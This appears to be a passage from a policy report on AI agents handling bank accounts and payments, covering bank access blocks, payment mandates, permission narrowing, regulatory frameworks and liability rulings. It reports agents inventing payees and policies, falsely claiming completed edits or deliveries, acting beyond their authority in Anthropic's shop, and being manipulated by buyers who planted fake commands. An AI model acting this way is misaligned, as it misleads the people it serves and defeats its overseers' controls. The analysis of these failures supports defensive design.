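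British banks have been more willing to start with customer-facing agents. Several planned trials for 2026 with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of financial firms. The banks would run these agents themselves, which makes them a counterpart to Smart Cash. A British customer who gave her password to Muse would still raise the same problems as an American one.

### The deposit argument

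Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents from moving money, and they have told regulators about it. The average US checking account pays about 0.1% interest, while other accounts pay 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, that is $10 a year compared with $330 to $500. Most people never move their money to a higher-paying account, but an agent could do it for them every night.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated what this could cost. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, equal to 16% of their liabilities. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings. That figure assumes the banks would end up paying interest on every dollar, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Much of the money would go to depositors, who would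 be better off. Slok's wider concern is that banks lend out these cheap deposits, so losing them would affect the rest of the financial system.

The same suspicion arose well before Muse. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert* describes Cushion, a start-up whose chatbot, Fee Fighter, logged in to customers' accounts and disputed bank charges. It won back almost $1 million in fees in just over a year. One of the largest US lenders then warned Cushion's founder, Paul Kesserwani, that it might cut the start-up off, and urged him to use an approved intermediary instead. He feared that he couldn't contest fees through the intermediary's connection. The lender had both security and revenue reasons for the restriction, so it is hard to tell from outside how much each mattered.

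JPMorgan's 2025 dispute with Plaid was openly about money as well as safety. After finding that only 13% of the data requests it received came from customers making transactions, the bank moved to charge data companies for access. JPMorgan and Plaid eventually signed a paid agreement (PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*).

The banks reply that passwords are the problem. A JPMorgan spokeswoman told CNBC that the bank bars third parties from logging in with customers' credentials "because it is not safe", according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*, and the bank has said that it supports data sharing that customers authorise. The history partly supports this, since Wells Fargo was already advising customers against sharing credentials when Cushion was fighting fees, years before an agent could have drained the bank's deposits. Read-only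 access also leaves the banks exposed to some competition, because an agent that can see a balance can tell its user that another bank pays 4%, and she can move the money herself.

Transfers between accounts in the customer's own name would help separate the banks' security concerns from their interest in keeping deposits. An agent limited to these transfers could not pay a stranger, whether it had invented the payee or taken one from a planted instruction. A bank could allow them through a permissioned connection, with a cap and no shared password. JPMorgan, Citigroup and Schwab have announced no such exception for outside agents, and they would lose deposits through these transfers. The banks could reasonably object that an agent might still move too much and cause an overdraft that someone has to pay for, but a cap would deal with most of that risk. The missing exception suggests that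 the banks' decision is partly about keeping deposits, but it doesn't show that their security concerns are a pretext.

David Sacks, a technology investor, has argued that banks should support agents that act at a user's direction. He wrote that most of what Axios described was customers sharing their logins, and was in no way a cyberattack. The Blaze's sympathetic account, *Banks warn customers* (2026), quotes him calling read-only access a sensible interim step and conceding that full access with a customer's credentials needs more care. Sacks and the banks differ less in practice than their tone suggests, since both accept letting agents read accounts now. They disagree about whether to move quickly beyond that.

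### The limits that AI developers set

Some developers have adopted the read-only rule themselves. TechRadar reports that Google's Gemini gained a read-only feature for analysing spending and tracking payments through Google Wallet, and that Anthropic launched a similar tool in November 2026. Muse's finance features also read accounts, which users connect through Plaid, and give guidance on balances, transactions and investments.

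In 2025 OpenAI trained its ChatGPT agent to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers, and Anthropic blocked the first version of its browser extension from financial websites. A trained refusal works only if the model recognises what it is being asked to do, and a model that has misread the situation may not. Blocking websites is safer because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. A connection with no payment function is safer still, because the agent can't use it to make a payment.

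Agents face looser limits in shopping than in banking. Cybernews reports that Muse can fill in forms, negotiate and make purchases, and that Meta covers damage, loss, price drops and some other problems up to $1,000 per claim. American Express has agreed to be an authorised connection in Muse, letting users grant, limit and revoke access. But Amazon blocked Muse from its marketplace in September, saying that the agent appeared to capture and store customers' credentials.

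### Mandates, caps and registration

Theo Wasserberg of the fintech company Embat told ABC Money that companies should control agents the way they already control staff who pay bills. A company's mandate with its bank names who may act on the account, sets limits, requires two approvals and leaves a record of who authorised what. He thinks an agent should have a similar digital mandate instead of open-ended credentials. He expects access to widen as trust grows, as it did when companies began building banking services into their own products.

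Requiring two approvals protects a company because two employees rarely make the same mistake independently. Copies of the same model may well make the same mistake when they work from the same faulty tool output, so if an agent gives the first approval, the second has to come from a person or from software that checks the payee against a separate list.

Visa and Mastercard began building payment systems for consumers' AI agents in 2025. Under Mastercard's Agent Pay, an agent must register before it can pay, and it then uses a token tied to that agent. Visa's Intelligent Commerce also replaces the card number with a token, and it lets the cardholder set spending limits and other conditions. Visa later added the Trusted Agent Protocol, in which an agent signs its requests so that a shop can tell it from an ordinary bot. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, focuses on the mandate,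 which is the user's signed authorization for a purchase. A user can sign for an exact basket of goods, or sign conditions in advance and let the agent buy while she is away.

Meta is developing its own registration scheme with Sierra, an AI customer service company. The scheme, called Poppy, covers how an agent identifies itself, gets the customer's permission and deals with a company. Registration would let a bank tell an agent from the customer. The bank could then give the agent a lower limit, log its actions separately and cut it off without locking the customer out. Registration would not make the agent's statements more accurate, so a registered agent could still make up a delivery date.

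Consumers seem to want limits like these. PYMNTS found that only 35% would let an agent access their saved payment credentials. It also reports that people want an agent to ask permission before completing a purchase.

Federal rules may settle whether US banks have to accept agents. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau required banks to share account data, for free, with third parties that a customer authorises. Bank trade groups sued, and a court stopped the agency from enforcing the rule. In August 2026 the agency sent a revised proposal to the White House for review. It is still undecided whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's authorised representative. According to National Law Review, a rule that endorsed permissioned connections and allowed reasonable fees would probably give banks the legal footing and the incentive to let agents in through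 such connections, each with its own permissions and limits.

### One purchase through a mandate

Suppose the manager of a small office needs toner for a printer. She signs a mandate that lets her agent make one purchase of toner for that printer model from a shop called Harlow Supplies, before Friday, for no more than $90 including delivery. The card network issues a token that works once, at that shop, up to that amount. The right cartridge costs $74, plus $6 for delivery.

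The agent might invent a seller, such as a cheaper Harlow outlet called Harlow Direct, and try to pay there. The charge fails because the merchant doesn't match the token. The agent might also get the amount wrong, for instance by inventing a minimum order of ten cartridges. That order comes to $740 before delivery, and the charge fails again. In both cases the protection works even if no one notices the confabulation, because the network compares two recorded values and doesn't need to check whether the agent's claims are true.

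Now suppose the shop's compatibility page fails to load, and the agent makes up a false claim that another cartridge, at $71, fits the printer. The purchase is from the right shop, before Friday, and comes to $77 with delivery. It meets every condition the network can check, so the charge goes through and the office receives toner it cannot use. The agent could also have made up a returns policy, and the manager would find out only when she tried to send the cartridge back.

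A mandate that named the product code would help. The network would still not check the code, but the shop's software could compare it with the basket before charging the card. This would catch the error if the manager had copied the code from the old cartridge. But if the agent suggested the code and she signed, the mandate would record the agent's confabulation as her instruction, and the wrong cartridge would pass the check. Signing the exact basket has the same weakness, since a cartridge name and a price of $71 don't show whether the cartridge fits. She would need to see the shop's own compatibility list next to the agent's choice.

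An agent can also make a false report after a payment is correctly refused. When the network declines the order for ten cartridges, the agent may still tell the manager that toner is on its way. The card statement will show no charge, but she may not check it until the printer runs out of toner.

In this example the mandate caps the possible loss at $90, and the shop will probably take the cartridge back. That is much safer than a password login, where only the limits on the manager's own account would have restricted payments to the invented seller. The protection weakens when the same error repeats. A company that gave this mandate to agents in fifty branches could buy fifty useless cartridges for a total of $3,850, and no declined charge would alert anyone.

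## The case for narrowing what the system may do

An agent authorized only to buy one toner cartridge can still do something useful, but it loses most of its power to do damage. Supporters of narrowing would limit agents the same way in other work, with fewer permissions as the consequences of an error grow. They think a company can split most tasks so that the agent keeps the harmless part. For example, a bank that doesn't trust an agent with refunds can still let it look up a fee.

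A company can narrow an agent's job without knowing exactly how often the agent confabulates. That rate is hard to measure, but the agent's permissions are on record, so the company can work out the most harm the agent could do with them. The agent in the earlier example saves $2 on each supplier payment and was worth using only if fewer than one payment in 25,000 went to an invented account. If it may pay no more than $200 and staff handle the larger payments, it is worth using at any error rate below one in 100. About 300 test payments without an error would show that, compared with 75,000 for the wider permission. But the company gives up the savings on its larger payments.

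### One service agent, split in two

In *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown gives an example of such limits for banks that buy an agent from a supplier. A customer-service agent may answer questions about accounts and schedule appointments, but it may not waive fees, issue refunds or accept liability for a claim.

Suppose a customer complains that her bank wrongly charged her a $35 overdraft fee. The bank's AI agent can find the charge, explain it and book a call with an employee who can cancel it. If the agent misreads the date of the charge, she gets a wrong explanation, which the employee can correct on the call. If the agent could waive fees itself, the same misreading could lose the bank money, and the agent might repeat the mistake for every customer with a similar complaint.

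The bank can enforce some of these prohibitions more easily than others. Waiving a fee or issuing a refund changes the bank's records, and software can block the change. But the agent can accept liability just by writing a sentence in a chat. To prevent that, the bank has to control what the agent writes, for example by using fixed wording for all replies to claims or by having an employee approve each one. The same problem arises if the agent tells the customer that her fee has been waived when it hasn't.

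The tasks a system is still permitted to do carry risk too. According to National Law Review, the main US bank regulator says hallucinations about fees, interest rates, account status and bank policies could create legal liability and harm customers. The regulator encourages banks to limit what automated systems may tell customers and to require verification where the impact is higher. A bank could follow this advice by having ordinary software copy the fee from the price list into the reply, so the model never writes the number itself.

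### Three places to put a limit

The bank can put the rule against waiving fees in the model's instructions, the text it receives before each conversation. This costs almost nothing, and the bank can change the wording in a minute. But everything else in the conversation also affects what the model does. The model may stop following the rule in a long exchange, a customer may get it to break the rule, or it may make up grounds for an exception, such as a supervisor's approval.

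Alternatively, the developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, as OpenAI did for bank transfers. A trained refusal doesn't depend on a line of text that the bank might forget to include, though it still fails if the model misreads the request. But developers train for dangers common to many users, so they are unlikely to train a model on one bank's rules about overdraft fees.

The remaining option is a permission that software outside the model enforces. The agent's credentials may give it no access to the fee records, or a gate may check each proposed action against a list of rules before it runs. If the model mistakenly tries to waive the fee, the software rejects the request, because enforcement doesn't depend on the model's judgment of what it may do. An instruction or a trained refusal relies on the model to apply the limit, and a model that makes up facts about fees can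 also make up facts about its own authority.

This protection covers the record but not the agent's reports about it. In HINTBench, the read-only agent claimed to have made an edit that the system had refused.

Outside enforcement also needs a rule that software can test, such as "no more than $50 per customer per month" rather than "a reasonable gesture of goodwill." The facts being tested must come from a source other than the agent. Suppose a shop's software allows a refund only when a parcel arrived damaged, but the agent fills in the field that records the damage. If the agent invented the damage, the refund would still go through, and the log would show that the agent had followed the rule.

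### A test of outside enforcement

In *Organizational Control Layer*, Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026) placed a gate of this kind between a selling agent and the platform it sold on. The agent haggled with a simulated buyer for up to ten rounds. It opened at 180 and had a private minimum of 90, while the buyer could pay at most 120. Shi and colleagues used a language model to create 50 difficult buyers based on transcripts of real bargaining. Some invented personal crises to force the price down. Others tried to get the seller's bank details, planted fake system commands, refused to specify what they wanted or wasted time.

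The agent wrote each intended action in a structured format. In the baseline runs, the platform carried out the action directly. In the other runs, the control layer first checked it against the price floor, the agent's role and a set of privacy rules. By design, the layer can approve, revise or block an action, or escalate it to a higher authority. In the experiment, escalation meant an automatic correction, so an offer of $85 became $90.

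With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the control layer cut the share of negotiations in which the platform carried out at least one unsafe action from 88% to 0%. It raised the share that ended in a deal without any violation from 12% to 96%. The unprotected agent closed 94% of its deals but broke the rules 205 times, so counting only deals would have made it look successful. Both before-and-after comparisons come from a single run of 50 negotiations with GPT-5.4, although the abstract presents these gains as results from several models. Gemini-3.1 and Qwen-3.5 also closed 96% of their deals under the control layer.

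In a separate comparison, Shi and colleagues tested different places to put a limit by running the same 50 buyers against six versions of the seller.

| Version of the seller | Negotiations with a violation | Valid deals |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 94% | 6% |
| Rules in the instructions only | 98% | 2% |
| Outside check on the price floor only | 42% | 50% |
| Outside check that only blocks | 0% | 62% |
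| Control layer without automatic correction | 0% | 60% |
| Full control layer | 0% | 94% |

Reminding the model of the rules did not help, though the difference between 94% and 98% is only two negotiations, too few to show that the reminder made things worse. The price check alone left many violations, presumably because it didn't cover bank details or unauthorised refunds. Blocking stopped every violation but lost more than a third of the deals. Letting the software replace a forbidden offer with an allowed one recovered most of them. Many forbidden actions have no such replacement. A gate can raise a price to the floor, but it cannot replace an invented supplier with the one the agent should have paid.

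The experiment is weaker evidence about confabulation than about manipulation, because the buyers pushed the agent into breaking rules, whereas a confabulating agent makes things up without being pushed. The price check would treat both cases alike because it tests only the number. But the layer would catch an invented warranty only if someone had written a rule about warranties.

The finding of zero violations also warrants caution. The layer enforced much the same rules that Shi and colleagues used to count violations, so a figure near zero was likely from the start. Even 50 negotiations without a violation are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that indirect wording may get past the checks, and they do not report results by type of buyer, so it is unclear whether the layer handles fake commands as well as it handles low offers.

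The seller also earned less in the main GPT-5.4 run, with an average reward of 18.39 with control and 26.95 without it. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the loss of gains that came from breaking the rules. But they found that the uncontrolled seller did slightly better in some markets, such as those where the buyer's limit was close to the seller's floor. They did not test a buyer who works out the correction rule, and such a buyer could keep offering exactly the minimum.

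### The OCC's framework for banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, included the idea of narrowing in a guide for its examiners, issued on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The bulletin's title is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) states that a bank's controls could become more intensive as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. Uses with more serious potential consequences may justify tighter limits on autonomy and more direct human oversight.

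The OCC judges a system's risk by what it may do and gives little weight to how advanced it is. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors for sorting uses into tiers: the consequences of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers and finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how well people can explain the output, and the system's origin. The examples in the table come from Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

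| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly with some autonomy; hard or impossible to reverse; large effect on money or customers | Autonomous payment agent, real-time credit decisions, releasing fraud holds |
| 2, high | Acts under human monitoring, or carries much weight in a decision | Agent-initiated messages to customers, AI-assisted underwriting, handling money-laundering alerts |
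| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible | Summarising internal documents for credit memos, assisted research |
| 4, low | Takes no direct action and sees no customer or financial data | General questions from employees, internal productivity tools |

The same kind of tool can fall into different tiers. The OCC puts ordinary code assistance in the lowest tier, but moves it to the second when it changes internal code or access to data. The customer-service agent would probably also fall in the second tier if it sends messages to customers on its own, even without the power to waive fees. That placement fits the finding that agents misstate what they read, and suggests that the harmless part of a customer-facing job may be smaller than it looks.

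The OCC points to controls that suit agents, including granting only the permissions the job requires, limits on how fast an agent can act, and switches that shut it down. It doesn't prescribe a scoring formula or a fixed set of controls for each tier, as Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains.

A written purpose statement comes before any of these controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may record what a system is and is not for, who may use it, which data and systems it may access, what actions it could take, and when a person has to review or suspend it. Mayer Brown reports that the OCC suggests stating these boundaries in testable terms. For example, "May read the fee record; may not change it; passes every waiver request to staff"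 is testable because an auditor can compare each clause with the agent's credentials and log, whereas "Helps customers with fees" is too vague to check.

The OCC also suggests treating activity outside the approved purpose as "a control failure even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable". Suppose the service agent waives a $35 fee, though it isn't approved to, and the customer was entitled to the waiver. A manager who checked only the result would see nothing wrong. But the agent may have made up its reason and happened to be right, and the same gap in its permissions would let it waive fees that customers do owe. Treating the correct waiver as a failure lets the bank close the gap before it loses money.

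The framework does not bind banks, and Steptoe notes that the OCC does not even expect them to use it to assess themselves. If a bank ignores it, an examiner can raise a concern. But according to Crowell & Moring, rules in force since 2 November 2026 allow a formal criticism, known as a "matter requiring attention", only for an actual violation of banking or related law, or an imprudent practice that poses a material financial risk. A bank could therefore give a payment agent very wide permissions without breaching the framework, though it would still have to obey existing laws on payments and consumer protection.

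### Singapore's framework and the US federal rule

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework on the same subject ten months earlier, on 22 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as guidance for organisations on deploying agents responsibly. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: bounding risks at the start, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly.

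To bound risks, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* has an organisation first decide which uses are suitable for an agent and then define the agent's limits and permissions. A company may therefore conclude at the first step that an agent shouldn't do the task at all. The OCC's examiners, by contrast, start from uses that a bank has already chosen or is planning. Singapore's framework is also addressed directly to every kind of organisation that deploys agents there. It is voluntary, but organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

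In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget set a stricter rule for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI in memorandum M-25-21. A system counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for instance where compliance would seriously impede critical work, and can exempt limited pilots.

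The memorandum makes removal the penalty for lacking safeguards. It does not set a maximum rate of false statements, so an agency may keep a system that sometimes confabulates if it tests and monitors the system properly. Still, the threat of removal gives agencies a reason to test that neither the OCC nor Singapore can supply through guidance alone.

### A shop with stricter procedures

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase of the office shop, in which Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic gave it more tools for finding information, including a web browser, a customer database and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. But Anthropic still did not let Claudius make payments, so that a person would check every purchase.

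The shop did much better, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic counted forced procedures among the most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius had tended to promise a low price and quick delivery immediately. Its new prompts required it to look up both first, which made its prices higher and its delivery times longer but more realistic. This procedure was only an instruction, and it worked better than the reminders in Shi and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that all of their buyers were designed to be difficult, while Anthropic's employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts.

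Anthropic also added a tool for creating payment links so that Claudius could collect money before ordering. The tool should make errors like the invented Venmo account less likely too, because Claudius no longer has to write payment details from memory.

Anthropic also tried using a second agent, Seymour Cash, to check Claudius. Cash acted as chief executive and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. The two agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots.

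Most of the remaining failures involved offers, agreements or announcements, which the agents could make without a payment tool. An employee proposed fixing a price for a large quantity of onions months in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until someone told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 hourly wage it offered was below California's minimum. During a vote to name the chief-executive agent, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive of the shop.

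It is unclear how much of the improvement came from narrowing. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same period, and it gives no count of confabulations for either phase.

### A probate chatbot and a prescription pilot

The Alaska Court System tried to make its chatbot, AVA, safe by limiting it to questions about probate, the legal process for dealing with a dead person's property. Its designers meant it to rely on the court system's own probate documents. In January 2026, shortly before the planned launch, NBC News reported that the project had taken more than a year instead of the intended three months. In testing, AVA had suggested that users seek help from the alumni network of an Alaska law school, although the state has no law school.

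That error shows the weakness of limiting a system by subject. Someone dealing with probate might naturally ask where to find legal help, so a filter that kept AVA on probate would have let the wrong answer through. The narrow subject did make testing more manageable, since staff could list likely questions and compare the answers with the court's documents. Even so, the court's administrators stopped expecting AVA to do everything that the court's human helpers do.

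Utah narrowed a more dangerous task, prescribing drugs. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor deciding each case. The system may only renew existing prescriptions. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes pain medication, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and injectables. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before they take effect. After that, they review renewals that have already taken effect, and eventually only a sample of them.

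The drug list limits the harm, and software can enforce it by checking the drug name on each renewal against the list. This check cannot detect whether the system correctly recorded what the patient said about side effects. If the system invented "no side effects" for a permitted drug, the renewal would pass the check, and only the physicians' review would be likely to catch the error. That review becomes lighter as the system builds up a record, although 250 renewals without an error would still be compatible with an error rate of a little over 1%.

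Utah's design is more careful than a permanent permission or a permanent ban. The system starts with a small scope, and any further independence depends on evidence from the same task. If the system makes errors with one class of drugs, the state could also stop renewals in that class and let the others continue.

### A narrow job and an invented policy

The main objection to narrowing what a system may do is that a narrow system can still confabulate. Cursor's support bot answered support emails for one product, which is about as narrow as a customer-facing job gets, yet it made up a policy to explain why customers were being logged out. A read-only agent could have made the same mistake, since writing the reply did not require permission to change anything.

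The bot's job was narrow, but when a customer asked why she had been logged out, Cursor itself did not yet know. Truell, Cursor's co-founder, explained that the company had recently changed how it secured login sessions and was investigating whether this had caused the problem. The bot answered with a made-up rule that sounded plausible. Limiting it to fewer subjects would not have helped unless they excluded logins, which are a routine subject for a support desk.

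Supporters of narrowing can answer that Cursor limited the wrong thing. It could have let the bot state a policy only by quoting a published page, and had it pass the question to a person when no page matched. Software could have checked that the quoted words appeared on the page. These limits would have stopped the bot from inventing a policy, though it could still have quoted a real one that didn't apply. They would also have sent more questions to staff, probably including many the bot could have answered correctly.

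They can also point out that the bot could not act on customers' accounts. If it could have, it might have enforced the policy it invented, for example by blocking anyone who used two devices. Cursor would then have had to find and restore those accounts as well as correct a false statement. Narrow permissions reduce the damage from a confabulation even when they don't make confabulations less frequent. Reducing the frequency usually takes other measures, such as the price checks in Anthropic's shop or the requirement in Sethi and colleagues' experiment that a model state whether a lookup had worked.

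This is a serious limitation for a company whose agent mainly talks to customers, because a false statement may be the worst thing the agent can produce. Cursor responded by labelling AI-written support emails. The label warns customers to be careful, but a customer who receives an invented policy still has to find out that it is false.

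## The case for leaving the task open and making someone answer for errors

Cursor lost subscribers after its bot invented a policy, and it began labelling the bot's emails though no law required it. People who would leave high-stakes tasks open to AI systems want to add to that pressure by making someone pay for the errors. They argue that a company that pays for its system's mistakes will restrict the system wherever that is worth the cost, and that it knows its own work better than a legislator does.

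If the company using the supplier-payment agent bears the $50,000 loss from a payment to an invented account, it has good reason to find out whether the agent errs rarely enough to be worth using. If the agent doesn't, the company has good reason to cap its payments or stop using it for the task. If someone else bears the loss, the company still saves $2 on each payment, so it may keep the agent running at almost any error rate. A legislator deciding whether to allow such agents would have to write one rule for companies whose savings, losses and safeguards all differ.

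Liability also covers tasks that any list of bans would probably omit. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) gives two examples, a restaurant review site with AI summaries and a site that summarises laws. It argues that liability is one of the public's main ways to demand accuracy.

The argument depends on four conditions. Someone has to notice the loss and be able to trace it to the system. Money has to be able to compensate for the loss. Whoever could have prevented the error has to pay, because a company has little reason to fix a fault that only its customers pay for.

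### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case met all four conditions. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver. The airline's chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada had no such rule, and the reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel.

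Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, applied within the 90 days and spent months emailing Air Canada. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still did not pay the refund, so Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, which published its reasons in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

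Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. It also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page, and it relied on terms in its tariff, the contract governing its tickets. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, rejected all three arguments. He called the first "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. He rejected the second because customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't, and the third because Air Canada had not produced the tariff terms.

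Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and was therefore liable for negligent misrepresentation. He awarded C$650.88, which he calculated as the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. With interest and fees, the total came to C$812.02.

The decision is narrower than its reputation suggests. It came from a small-claims tribunal, which cannot bind other courts, although PYMNTS presents it as establishing that companies are liable for what their AI systems state. The tribunal asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care, so an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a defence. A suitable contract term might also have helped if Air Canada had produced one. Air Canada never explained how the chatbot worked, so it is unclear whether a language model invented the rule or an employee wrote a bad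 script, but Rivers's reasoning would apply to either.

### Later rulings

A German court reached a similar result in 2026, in a case about a chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a company run by two doctors (DLA Piper, 2026). The chatbot allegedly told visitors that the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, which was false. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the doctors, as managing directors, were responsible for the chatbot's statements regardless of its training data. A consumer organisation brought the case under unfair competition law, so no patient had to sue.

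A developer, OpenAI, did better in an American defamation case. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued the company after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI. ChatGPT had carried warnings that it could be wrong, the journalist had not believed the claim, and Walters could not show that it had harmed him. Even so, Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* advises companies not to rely on the defence that the model made a mistake, and predicts that courts will hold it against a company if it does nothing after a complaint.

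The different outcomes make some sense if liability should depend on the ability to prevent an error. Air Canada could have checked its chatbot's answers against its own fare rules, and the doctors knew their own qualifications. OpenAI could not check every statement about every person, though it could make the model decline to answer more often.

### Terms that make the customer pay

Banks, by contrast, have been shifting liability towards their customers. National Law Review reports that Wells Fargo's terms of 24 November 2026 treat an AI agent's requests as the customer's own, state that using an outside agent is "at your own risk", and disclaim any duty to monitor it.

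The customer is responsible even when the agent exceeds the authority she gave it, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish news report. She also has to withdraw the agent's permission in time, keep proof that she did so and show it if the bank asks. She remains liable until the bank has been told. A Wells Fargo spokesperson said that customers can grant and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank cannot always see it. The concern is reasonable, but the rule does little about confabulation, because a customer who doesn't know that her agent has invented a payee has no reason to withdraw its permission before the money is sent.

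The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already applied a similar rule to people. It made customers responsible for transactions by anyone they had authorised, including transactions they "did not want or intend". The comparison with an agent is imperfect. A customer who lets her brother use her account knows him and can ask him for the money if he pays the wrong person. If an agent made the same mistake, she would have to claim against the company that supplied it, because software has no money.

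Under JPMorgan's new agreement for Chase customers, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does, and the bank will treat the agent's instructions as her own. Citi's customers are also responsible for what outside agents do in their accounts, even if the tool leaks their login details or someone hacks it, Realtid reports. According to TechRadar, Citi doesn't extend this liability to customers who use its own AI tools. That distinction is easy to defend, since Citi can test its own tools but not outside ones such as Meta's. In a November email, Ally warned customers of significant losses. Retailers are doing something similar. Target, for example, now classifies purchases by agents as authorised by the customer, according to Black Enterprise.

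JPMorgan and Citi moved the cost of agents' errors to customers but kept blocking agents, which suggests that fear of paying for errors was not their only reason. Wells Fargo roughly fits the pattern of a bank that had only that fear and could relax its block once customers carried the cost.

### What US law allows

These terms apply only as far as the law permits, as Wells Fargo's and JPMorgan's terms acknowledge. The law differs for bank transfers, credit cards and wires.

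Regulation E implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and covers debit card payments and most other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Bits about Money's *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes* explains that the regulation was deliberately designed to put losses from stolen cards and other unauthorised use on the banks. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days generally loses no more than $50. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* says that a bank can't make her pay more by contract or because she carelessly wrote her PIN on the card.

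The protection covers only unauthorised transfers. According to DLA Piper (2025), a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. The regulation excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave her card or login, until she tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. This exception is the legal basis for the banks' new terms.

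Lawyers disagree about how well the regulation fits AI agents. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) treats liability between customer and bank as largely settled in the bank's favour, even when the agent does something the customer never intended. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, says only that the limit on a consumer's liability may not apply. Lande (2026) warns that agents could greatly increase what banks owe under the regulation. Realtid notes that neither regulators nor courts have decided whether an AI agent counts as someone the customer gave access to. Hill (2026), in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, reports that lawyers expect litigation over the question.

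Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which protects the customer more. A payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. But the cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. If a household rather than an office had received the toner cartridge that didn't fit, it could try to get its money back this way, and Goodwin expects that in practice the seller would bear the loss. The seller, having sent exactly what the agent ordered, would then pay for a compatibility claim that the agent had made up.

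Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in much the same form, governs wires and commercial payments. The bank and the customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a code sent to a phone. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if she did not authorise it. Orrick's *Managing Fraud Risk in Consumer Wires* (2025) explains that if Regulation E covered consumer wires, banks might have to refund fraudulent ones in full and would generally have to credit the customer provisionally within ten business days. Customers therefore have the least protection on the payments that are largest and hardest to reverse.

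### When the agent invents the account number

Suppose a woman tells her AI agent to pay her plumber $400 from her checking account. The agent cannot open the invoice, so it makes up an account number and sends the money there. The account happens to belong to a stranger.

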